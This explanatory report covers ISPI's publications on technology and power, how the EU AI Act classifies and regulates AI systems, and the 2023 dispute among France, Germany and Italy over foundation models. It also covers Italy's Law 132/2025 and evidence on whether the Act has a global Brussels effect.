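# ISPI on the EU AI Act and European digital sovereignty

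## What ISPI is and what the AI Act does

The Italian Institute for International Political Studies (ISPI, from its Italian name) is a foreign-affairs think tank in Milan. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. ISPI's authors treat digital technology as a matter of power between states. The Act is directly relevant to this because the EU has written detailed rules for a technology whose leading firms are mostly American and Chinese.

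### ISPI and its publications

ISPI was founded in 1934, and its publisher, Ledizioni, describes it as an independent think tank. Some of its research programmes cover regions, such as the Middle East and North Africa, and others cover themes. The programme relevant to AI is the Centre on Cybersecurity, which ISPI promotes jointly with Leonardo, a large defence company whose main shareholder is the Italian state.

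Some of ISPI's work has also had public funding. The imprint of Fabio Rugge's edited volume *AI in the Age of Cyber-Disorder* (2020), published jointly with the Brookings Institution in Washington, lists support from the Policy Planning Unit of Italy's foreign ministry. It also carries a disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily those of the ministry, ISPI or Brookings. The ministry has a record of ISPI's *The Global Quest for Strategic Autonomy in Cyberspace* (2022) too, but it mentions no funding. None of this shows that a sponsor shaped a conclusion, but a defence company co-promotes the centre behind Rugge's book, which is relevant to his claim that every state has a duty to build its "cyber power".

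ISPI publishes commentaries, dossiers and edited reports, which carry different weight. A commentary is a short signed article, usually reacting to a recent event. A dossier gathers short pieces on one question, framed by an editor. An edited report is a book with chapters and footnotes; the 2020 volume has more than 150 pages. Each claim belongs to the person who signed the text, so "ISPI argues" is accurate only where the institute speaks in its own name, which it rarely does.

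The ISPI texts closest to AI rules and digital sovereignty are these:

| Text | Date | Editor | Main claim or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Global Race for Technological Superiority* (report, with Brookings) | 2019 | Fabio Rugge | The security implications of technological competition; one chapter asks whether authoritarian regimes will lead |
| *AI in the Age of Cyber-Disorder* (report, with Brookings) | November 2020 | Fabio Rugge | AI will accelerate a confrontation between states already under way in cyberspace |
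| *Governing Cyberspace* (dossier) | 14 September 2021 | Luigi Martino | Cyber diplomacy is urgent, but American and Russian views of the threat differ |
| *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (dossier) | 7 June 2022 | Luigi Martino | Can helping other states build cyber capacity strengthen multilateralism? |
| *EU and US: Cyber Friends or Digital Foes?* (dossier) | 17 June 2022 | Alberto Guidi | Sanctions on Russia highlighted the need for reliable supply chains; are the EU's initiatives enough? |

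Guidi's dossier comes closest to the subject of EU digital sovereignty. The two books predate the proposal for the AI Act, and the ministry's summaries of the dossiers do not mention the Act. The list ends in June 2022, well before the Act took its final form. These texts are good evidence of how ISPI's authors framed technology and power, but not of an ISPI view on the Act's provisions. ISPI may have published one elsewhere.

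### Europe's place in AI, as the 2020 volume had it

Rugge's own chapter starts with cyberspace, which he calls a "domain of ambiguity". Victims struggle to identify an attacker, and attack costs far less than defence. States also enter each other's networks to prepare for conflict, so one state's search for security makes the others less secure. Rugge argues that AI inherits these features because it runs on the same networks and data, and that it also leaves people less time to decide. He concludes that an arms race for technological supremacy has begun, with investment "in particular in the United States, China and Russia".

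Europe is not on that list. Rugge places it in the wider group of liberal democracies, which he says must keep their technological edge without giving up the values that distinguish them from autocracies. He expects little help from international rules and considers common norms for algorithmic warfare "highly unlikely". But his list is based on political priority and state investment in a strategic contest, so it is a weak guide to Europe's standing in research or industry.

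Two shorter discussions in the book deal directly with EU policy. Thomas Campbell, a consultant who had worked for the US government, writes that in April 2018 the EU called for every member state to prepare a national AI strategy by mid-2019. Several missed the deadline. Italy published a first draft on 31 July 2019, after a government white paper the year before. Campbell found that most of the strategies he reviewed contained little more than generalities about cybersecurity, and he judged the EU's own reports equally broad.

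Darrell West of Brookings described the European Commission's white paper of February 2020, which already contained the main idea of the later Act, that rules should be proportionate to risk. The Commission would define "high risk" by sector and intended use together, and it named transport, healthcare, energy and parts of government for close oversight. Elsewhere, firms could rely on self-regulation and voluntary labels. West presented this alongside his own narrower proposal that the United States use "AI impact assessments", modeled on environmental impact statements, for publicly financed projects.

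These chapters describe a Europe that writes strategies and guidelines while other powers compete for the lead. This is the view of three individual authors in a book about cybersecurity, two of them writing from the American side of the Atlantic. But the chapters raise early on the Act's unresolved question of how much a power gains by regulating a technology in which others lead.

### How the AI Act works

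The Act is product law. Italy's digital agency, AgID (2026), places it within the New Legislative Framework, the EU rules that already govern machinery and medical devices. Under that framework, a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements, then marks it and sells it throughout the single market. Public authorities check products already on sale. Large firms often also apply such standards outside the EU, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

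The Act, in the form that the EU adopted in 2024, has four levels of risk, as Scorza and Massimi (2025), in *AI Act*, explain:

- Prohibited practices. Scorza and Massimi's example is a system for behavioural manipulation. The ban applies where subliminal or deceptive techniques distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.
- High-risk systems, for instance software that ranks job applicants. This level takes in listed uses in areas such as education, credit, policing and border control. It also takes in AI that serves as a safety component in products for which EU law already demands an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.
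- Systems with transparency duties, such as a customer-service chatbot, which must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal-risk systems, such as a spam filter, for which the Act creates no product requirements.

A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. The Act has a separate chapter for foundation models, which governments and Parliament argued over in late 2023, and calls them "general-purpose AI models".

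Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, the company that develops the software and markets it under its own name, must first set up a process to find and reduce risks throughout the product's life. It must check that the training data are relevant and examine them for bias. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the software so that a person can understand and override its output. The software must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity.

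The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, the formal check against all these requirements. Providers of recruitment software carry out this check themselves. An independent body is required only for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, where existing law already calls for one. After the assessment, the provider must sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database before selling it. Because an employer can buy a hiring tool that no outsider has examined, much depends on what authorities do after it goes on sale.

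The employer, which the Act calls the "deployer", has duties as well. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers that the system is in use. Public bodies, and private firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

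The member states and the European Commission share enforcement. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems and can order a provider to correct or withdraw one. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A European AI Board, in which each member state has a seat, coordinates between them. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025), Italy's Law 132/2025 came into force on 10 October 2025 and designated AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency as the national authorities.

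The ceiling on fines depends on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large firms, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. For using a prohibited system, a company with €1 billion in turnover would thus face a fine of up to €70 million, and a start-up with €10 million in turnover up to €700,000. Providers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and in their case the Commission sets the fine.

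The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The contest that Rugge described in ISPI's 2020 volume, with its automated cyberattacks and shrinking time for decisions, therefore falls almost entirely outside the Act.

### From proposal to law

The Act took a little over three years to pass:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
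- 6 December 2022: the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, agrees its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its own position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, begins.
- 9 December 2023: the negotiators reach a political deal after three days of talks.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the text by 523 votes to 46.
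- 21 May 2024: the Council gives its final approval.
- 12 July 2024: the Act appears in the EU's Official Journal.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

Shortly after the December deal, Eunews (2024) reported that protecting fundamental rights was the common starting point, but that critics feared over-regulation would keep European companies from competing with rivals in the United States and China, which attract more investment and face no comparably strict rules.

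The AI Act's duties become binding in stages after its entry into force. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rest was due in August 2026, with another year for AI inside regulated products. The digital omnibus on AI, a proposal to simplify the Act, reopened this timetable. In *Is Brussels giving in to pressure from the US and Big Tech*, the Italian outlet Startmag reports delays and new exemptions for businesses, along with a ban on sexual deepfakes.

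### Digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy

Digital sovereignty is Europe's ability to control, or freely choose, the digital technology it depends on. Strategic autonomy is the EU's broader capacity to act on its own in security, trade and technology when it has to. Writers on the Act often use the two terms interchangeably.

European digital sovereignty is an awkward term because sovereignty traditionally belongs to states, and the EU is not one. Alpini (2022), in *La sovranità digitale europea*, therefore asks in what sense anyone can properly speak of it. The term's meaning has also changed. Bondi (2026), in *La sovranità dell'IA non è più solo una questione di dati*, observes that the debate was for years about where firms stored data and under whose law, but that with AI the question has become who controls the technology. Bondi draws on a study by IBM, which sells such technology,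 but the distinction holds without that study. For example, if a hospital keeps its records in a Milan data centre owned by an American company, the data are in Italy, but the company can still raise its prices or suspend the service.

Rugge described that kind of dependence in 2020, when he wrote that foreign suppliers might deny an essential service or divert data to exert political pressure. But he used the phrase "digital sovereignty" to warn against "autocratic interpretations" that would let governments close off a free and global internet. The phrase can refer to control over suppliers or control over citizens, which are very different aims.

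Conte (2026) argues in *L'autonomia strategica europea parte da Bruxelles, non da Washington* that strategic autonomy requires resilience, technological sovereignty and internal cohesion, but does not mean self-sufficiency. Ciampi, in a study of technological sovereignty at the national level, likewise treats it as a means towards the greatest possible strategic autonomy. On this view, technological sovereignty is one of several things that autonomy requires. If Europe made its own chips and models but its governments could not agree on sanctions, it would have a good deal of digital sovereignty and little strategic autonomy. It could also buy foreign software from several competing suppliers and still act alone, provided it could switch between them.

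Guidi's 2022 dossier shows how easily the terms can be used interchangeably. Its summary moves from "strategic autonomy in high-tech sectors" to "this digital sovereignty" within two sentences, then cites the Strategic Compass and the European Chips Act together. The Compass is chiefly a security and defence plan, so it belongs under autonomy. The Chips Act supports semiconductor production in Europe, which concerns sovereignty in the narrower sense.

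The obstacles to that narrower aim were clear before the AI Act was proposed. Polito (2021) pointed to Europe's dependence on foreign technology and services and to inadequate investment in its industrial policy in *La governance globale dei dati e la sovranità digitale europea*, a paper for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a Rome institute separate from ISPI. In *Una strategia digitale internazionale per l'Unione europea* (2025), the European Commission warned that countries slow to adopt AI risk compromising their sovereignty. The AI Act addresses only part of this problem. It gives European authorities power over the AI that firms sell and use in the single market, whoever made it, but it does not transfer any chips, data centres or models to European owners.

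## The 2023 dispute over foundation models and Italy's position

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy held up the AI Act over whether it should put binding duties on companies that build foundation models, or only on companies that turn those models into products. None of the ISPI texts listed above covers the dispute or Italy's interests in it. ISPI published a commentary on Europe and AI a year later, on 18 November 2024. *Sovranità digitale e proiezione internazionale* (Savini, 2026) cites it in a passage on new entrants to the contest between the United States and China, such as India and Saudi Arabia.

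Savini writes for Geopolitica.info, a study centre separate from ISPI, in a project that Italy's foreign ministry funds. In his view, Italy needs to protect its digital sovereignty and the competitiveness of an economy that is strong in manufacturing but fragmented in advanced technology, and it also wants a say in global digital rules. These interests do not clearly support either side of the 2023 dispute. A manufacturer that buys a model from abroad benefits if the law makes the supplier disclose how the model works, while an Italian start-up training its own model would prefer fewer duties.

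### Why foundation models did not fit the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It classed software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of what employers do with it. A single foundation model can translate a recipe, write computer code or rank applicants, and its developer cannot know in advance which of these a customer will choose. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) points out that such models were almost unknown in April 2021 and that the proposal did not mention them.

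Without rules for models, the duties would fall on the last company in the chain. A small firm in Turin that built a recruitment tool on an American model, for example, would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to check for bias in training data it had never seen. Verfassungsblog argues that such firms often lack the information, money or technical means to correct a model's faults. Others thought the law should cover only finished products. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes both camps and compares the model to a wholesale component in telecoms, which regulators supervise even though consumers never buy it directly.

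Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties on every foundation model, whatever its size. Before selling a model, its developer would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts involved;
- check its training data for bias and suitability;
- test the model's performance and security throughout development;
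- write documentation for the companies that build on it;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. In the autumn, Spain, which then chaired the Council, sought a compromise. According to Bareis (2023), a technology researcher in Karlsruhe, Parliament and the Spanish presidency proposed tiered rules, with stricter requirements only for "high-impact" models.

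### The joint paper of France, Germany and Italy

Ministers from France, Germany and Italy met in Rome on 30 October 2023. Camera dei deputati's *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a briefing for members of Italy's lower house, lists their main topics as foundation models, the exclusion of policing and national security, and the classification of high-risk systems. At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, national officials objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the three governments' resistance to pressure from national AI companies. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no model developer of similar prominence.

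The three governments circulated their joint paper on 18 November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each developer publishes a model card, a short document on what the model can do and where it fails. It might give the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
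2. An AI governance body helps to write guidelines and can check the cards.
3. Companies report breaches of the code to that body, which makes suspected violations public where transparency calls for it.
4. No sanctions apply at first. If developers repeatedly leave breaches uncorrected during an observation period, the EU can design a sanction system after an impact assessment.

The paper required a card for every foundation model, although press coverage presented the scheme as voluntary. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the rules would bind only companies that signed up. However, the paper attached no penalty to the card requirement and set no length for the observation period. A developer could also have met the requirement by disclosing a bias without correcting it.

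The governments argued mainly that risk comes from how AI is used, not from the technology itself, so rules for models would contradict the Act's own logic. This is convincing for harms that depend on context. For example, a model that writes poor cover letters can do harm in an employment office but not in a game. The argument is less convincing for faults that arise in training, because the company that builds the final product often cannot see or remove them.

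They also warned against "un-tested norms" and administrative burdens that would hinder European developers. In their paper, they rejected a two-tier system in one sentence and gave no reason. The Decoder gives one from the Reuters report, which is that customers might trust smaller European providers less if strict rules covered only the largest providers, mostly American. That is possible, but if the aim was to help European developers, the case against tiers was weak. Tiers would have spared the smaller firms the cost of compliance, and any of them could have followed the stricter rules voluntarily to win customers.

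Critics objected mainly to self-regulation. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act* opposed self-regulation by providers as a threat to citizens' digital rights. On 26 November, Italian research associations in AI, computer vision and computational linguistics urged their government to work for clear rules on generative models. They argued that such rules would let Europe take the opportunities of AI more safely, even though they belong to the sector that lighter rules were supposed to help.

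Parliament continued to insist on putting duties in the law itself. On 19 November, Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) carried a Reuters report that the three-way agreement was expected to speed up the negotiations. Eight days later, the negotiators made no progress on foundation models at another technical meeting, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

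### Could the three states have blocked the Act?

They could not have done so alone. The Council adopts a law like this by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs more than 35% of the population, but it also needs at least four states. Eurostat's figures for 1 January 2025 give these shares:

| State | Population (millions) | Share of EU |
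|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.6 | 18.6% |
| France | 68.6 | 15.2% |
| Italy | 58.9 | 13.1% |
| Three states together | 211.1 | 46.9% |
| EU | 450.4 | 100% |

The shares were almost the same in 2023, so the three states were about 12 points above the population threshold for blocking the Act but one state short of the required four. If all the others had voted in favour, the Act would have passed with 24 states and only 53% of the population, because EU law treats the majority as reached when fewer than four states oppose. This rule prevents the three largest members from vetoing laws by themselves. Any fourth state would have been enough to block it, even Malta, with about 0.6 million people. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

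Italy was also easier to replace than its size suggests. France and Germany together have 33.8% of the EU's population, so without Italy they would have needed two more states with at least about 5.5 million people between them, such as Austria and Malta.

In practice, the three had more influence than this arithmetic suggests. The Council usually seeks consensus, and a presidency has little reason to force through a technology law against the EU's three largest economies. Verfassungsblog notes that fears of the law being blocked at a late stage lasted until the ambassadors' vote in February 2024.

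### The compromise: two sets of duties

The December 2023 deal made duties binding on all providers of general-purpose (foundation) models. They must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

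Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they present systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Camera dei deputati reports that the Council's mandate set the threshold at 10^26, while Parliament initially wanted one below 10^25.

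A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to learn from its error. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

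6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is below the line. The next table varies the two quantities:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

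The first and third rows roughly match two models in the Llama 3.1 family, which Meta released in July 2024. Even the larger one would not have faced the additional duties under the Council's original threshold. The second row shows that a company can also cross the threshold by training a mid-sized model for longer.

The Commission justified the 10^25 FLOP threshold by pointing to the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities it considered poorly understood. Verfassungsblog objected that the threshold measured a technical quantity instead of a model's effect on society, and that it would cover fewer than a handful of models in early 2024. Developers can calculate compute before release, when nobody yet knows how many people will use the model or what harm it will do. But the threshold becomes outdated quickly, because more models pass it as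 computing gets cheaper, and better training methods let models below it match the capabilities that originally justified it.

The three governments got neither of their main demands, since the duties are binding and the law has two tiers. They got more of what they wanted in the content of the duties. Verfassungsblog notes that providers in the lower tier have no duty to reduce the risks of their models. Their obligations are closer to the model card in the joint paper than to Parliament's June text. The law also lets providers use codes of practice to show compliance, and the 2024 text delayed the Commission's fines on providers until August 2026, a year after the duties began.

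### Italy's other demands and its vote

Foundation models were only one of Italy's concerns. Camera dei deputati describes a government that consistently supported common EU rules, wanted duties and penalties in proportion to risk, and wanted Europe to keep pace with the United States and China. Several of its specific requests can be compared with the Act of 2024:

| Italy's position in the Council | The Act as adopted |
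|---|---|
| Let companies assess their own systems, with the help of guidelines or examples | Providers of most listed high-risk systems do so |
| Treat AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, along with AI for out-of-court dispute resolution | Both are on the high-risk list |
| Presume that systems tested in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme, comply with EU law | Authorities must take sandbox results into account, but there is no automatic presumption |
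| Openness to assessments of the effect on fundamental rights | Mandatory for public bodies and some private users |
| Avoid excessive burdens on small and medium-sized firms | Lower fine ceilings and simpler documentation |

Italy also asked for clearer definitions, warned that narrow ones would soon be out of date, and wanted better coordination with banking and insurance law. The briefing records these requests but not the bargaining over them, so it cannot show that Italy obtained any of these results by itself. It does show that Italy was not simply against regulation, since Italy asked for strict treatment of AI in the courts.

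However, Italy wanted the law both to distribute duties along the whole supply chain and to protect small firms, and these positions were in tension. If model developers have few duties, the companies that use their models have to do more of the work, and many of those companies in Italy are small. The model cards proposed in the joint paper would have given them some information, but no right to a safer model.

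Italy eventually voted for the compromise, which the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved on 2 February 2024. Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati's *Audizione del Direttore generale del Centro Comune di Ricerca (JRC)* (2024) records the same result. Italy had also supported the Council's unanimous first position in December 2022.

### What Italy did at home

With Law 132/2025, Italy became the first member state with a comprehensive national framework law on AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). The AI Act is an EU regulation and applies directly in every member state, so Italy could not use a national law to relax the duties on foundation models that it had opposed in 2023. Article 3 of the Italian law also rules out new obligations beyond those of the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, which is consistent with Italy's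 argument in Brussels about burdens on companies.

The provisions on courts are consistent with it too. Under the law, judges alone interpret the law, assess the evidence and decide the case, whatever software they use. Other parts cover matters that the AI Act leaves largely to member states:

- The Ministry of Labour must set up an observatory on AI at work, as Cleary Gottlieb explains.
- People with disabilities have a right to full access to AI systems on equal terms, under Article 3 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025).
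- A new criminal offence covers the harmful distribution of deepfakes without the subject's consent.
- The state may invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies.
- When public bodies buy AI, the law directs them to favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

The last two measures address ownership and the location of data as well as regulation, so they concern digital sovereignty more directly than anything in the joint paper. But €1 billion spread across several technologies is small compared with the cost of developing leading models.

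The law fits less well with Italy's call for clarity and simplicity. In *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, Burelli finds the law's notion of "AI models" ambiguous, although Italy had asked for precise definitions of such terms. The law also gives the government broad powers to write the detailed rules later, so companies have to wait for them.

Enforcement is also complicated because the central bank, the financial and insurance regulators and the data protection authority keep their own roles alongside AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency. This respects the existing sector rules that Italy had wanted the Act to accommodate, but DLA Piper's *Diritto intelligente* (2025) warns of overlap, inconsistent enforcement and uncertainty for businesses. The authorities' independence is also in question. The AI Act requires them to act independently and impartially, but Savini notes that the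 prime minister has overall direction of national cybersecurity policy, in which the agency is the national authority. A state that buys AI and invests in the companies that make it also has a stake in the authorities' decisions.

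## Whether the AI Act sets rules for the rest of the world

Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Rugge and others writing for ISPI doubted that states would agree on rules for AI. The abstract of the volume that Rugge edited in November 2020, five months before the proposal, mentions a "lack of normative solutions in cyberspace", and Rugge thought common norms for algorithmic warfare very unlikely. These doubts concern security, which the AI Act leaves out, and agreements between states, not the possibility that one large market sets the rules alone.

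ISPI published the commentary "Europa e IA: il superpotere logora chi non ce l'ha" on 18 November 2024, after the AI Act's adoption. Savini cites it in his brief for Geopolitica.info (2026). The title, which adapts a quip associated with the Italian prime minister Giulio Andreotti, means roughly that superpower wears out those who lack it. It suggests that Europe is short of power in AI, but it is not an argument about regulation, and neither text amounts to an ISPI position on whether foreign companies or governments will adopt the EU's rules.

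### How the Brussels effect works

The theory that they will comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who developed the idea of the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, and Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, both test the AI Act against Bradford's conditions, of which there are five:

- A large market. Companies would rather comply than lose their European sales.
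- Capacity to regulate. The authorities have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to shut out products that break them.
- Strict rules. A product that meets the strictest standard can usually be sold under looser ones as well.
- Customers who cannot move. A company can relocate its headquarters, but its European customers stay in Europe, and the rules cover whatever it sells them.
- Products that are costly to make in two versions. Otherwise the company makes one for Europe and another for everyone else.

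When all five conditions hold, companies apply the EU rule worldwide because a single version is cheaper. This is the de facto form of the effect. In the de jure form, other states copy the law. The de facto form can lead to the de jure form, since companies that already follow the EU rule have a reason to oppose conflicting rules at home.

The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. Many websites around the world adopted its consent requests for all visitors, and Crum notes its influence on privacy laws in California and Brazil.

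Greenleaf, an independent scholar, distinguishes both forms of the Brussels effect from a law's legal reach beyond the EU's borders. The AI Act covers a foreign provider if its system's output is used in the EU, so an American company that follows the Act for its European customers is doing what the law requires. The Brussels effect begins when the company gives its American customers the same protections.

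### Where the chain breaks

Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants, both at home and in Europe. The first four conditions largely hold. The EU has about 450 million people, many large employers and decades of experience with product safety. The Act is strict on recruitment software. The company could not escape the rules by moving to another country, because they apply to software used in Europe.

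The fifth condition is not met. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Engler's 2022 analysis for Brookings, points out that developers of such software already build separate models for different jobs, regions and languages. They can follow the Act for their European models and choose which of its rules to apply to the rest. Automatic logging might spread everywhere because it costs little once it is built. Human oversight and careful testing cost money for every model, so many companies would skip them outside Europe.

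In a hypothetical case, a company runs ten models outside the EU, and compliance costs €50,000 per model. Following the Act everywhere would add €500,000. If keeping a separate European procedure costs €100,000, having two versions would be €400,000 cheaper.

The result is different for LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one worldwide pool of users. Splitting off the European part would be difficult and expensive, so Engler expected the Act to affect the whole platform.

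A company can also launch a product at home first and in Europe a year later. During that year, the size of the European market gives the EU no influence over the product. By the European launch, the original version may have so many customers that making a separate European one is worth the cost.

Crum disagrees with Almada and Radu about how often companies can split their products. Crum thinks splitting is easy, since AI applications work like plug-ins and lack the network effects that tie users to a platform. Almada and Radu reply, in effect, that most applications rest on general-purpose models from a few large suppliers, and that few companies could afford to maintain a separate European model. Crum is right about applications such as the recruitment tool, and Almada and Radu are right about the models underneath them. If the supplier tests and corrects its model to satisfy the EU,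 customers elsewhere get the improved model too, but they have no right to the technical documentation that the Act requires.

### The forecasts before adoption

Two forecasts from 2022 dealt with the Commission's proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act, while Engler expected a more limited effect.

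| Type of AI | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Worldwide compliance particularly likely for medical devices | Clear effect, but foreign companies and governments help to write the standards |
| AI for hiring and managing workers | Likely for some worker management systems | Strong on global platforms, weak for software built on local data |
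| Chatbots that must identify themselves | Modest chance that such notices spread | Likely on most websites, less so in phone apps made for one country |
| Prohibited practices | Small chance of influence abroad | Mostly confined to the EU |

The two agree more than their headlines suggest. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the high-risk rules would cover only 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and they expected little effect on credit scoring or government systems, whose markets are regional. They differ more on legislation. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a significant chance that the high-risk requirements would become the international gold standard, especially among the EU's trading partners, and thought China was more likely than the United States to imitate them. Engler expected the Act to inspire other laws but doubted that Europe alone would set a comprehensive standard.

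### Which states copied the law

On legislation, Engler's caution has held up better. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, by Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, found few imitators:

- Peru has two AI laws that follow the EU's approach, but analysts doubt that it has the means to enforce them.
- Brazil's Senate approved a bill with EU-style risk levels in late 2024. Industry pressure had already weakened some of its high-risk provisions before it reached the lower house.
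- Canada drafted a similar law, which lapsed in January 2025 when the prorogation of Parliament ended all pending bills.
- South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. It shares the EU's language of risk and transparency, but its fines stop at about €21,000, against up to €35 million or more under the AI Act.
- Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law.
- Switzerland has chosen targeted changes to existing laws.
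- The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand have preferred guidance, voluntary frameworks or existing law.

Norway is weak evidence for the theory because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt the EU's single-market law by treaty. It did not freely choose the Act as the best model available. The United Kingdom has taken a different approach, which *The New Rules of AI* (2025), an overview by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes as "compliance-lite" relative to the EU's.

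Bologa attributes the lack of imitation to the Act's complexity, its timing and the costs it imposes before a product's launch. She overstates the costs when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors, because most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own systems. Timing matters in another way, because China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force, so Beijing had less need of a European template. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* similarly predicts that the Act will have less influence than the GDPR because governments have more models to choose from.

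American states have also passed AI laws. Colorado's 2024 law requires safeguards against discrimination by AI in areas such as employment and housing, and California's 2025 law requires developers of large models to report on risks and safety measures. Both overlap with the AI Act, but the overlap alone does not show that either state copied it, because legislators worried about the same technology can reach similar rules independently.

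### What company disclosures show

The main evidence on companies is a dataset built by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, who describe their method in *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). The researchers gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, then chose mainly the largest companies in each, with roughly 60% from developed markets. They used a language model to extract only explicit statements from the companies' public reports and policies. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

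The Foundation's later analysis found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The percentage sounds large because it is a share of a small group. Applying the published percentages in turn gives these approximate numbers:

| Group | Share of the group above | Companies |
|---|---|---|
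| All companies in the dataset | – | 2,972 |
| Follow a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act as that framework | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |
| Are American | 35% | 34 |

Non-EU companies that cite the Act thus make up about 3% of the dataset. The 47% figure also depends on how many non-EU companies the researchers included. If non-EU companies were 80% of the sample, about 4% of them would cite the Act, compared with about 18% of EU companies. Nearly 40% of the non-EU group are information technology firms, which fits the theory that the effect is strongest where companies have the most to gain from European sales.

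Hajdari first says that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later says that it binds non-EU companies if their systems are used in the EU. The second is correct, and it changes what the figure means. A citation from a Californian software company may show only that the company sells in Europe and knows the law. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but they too want to keep selling in the EU. None of this shows that any of these companies treat customers outside the EU the same way.

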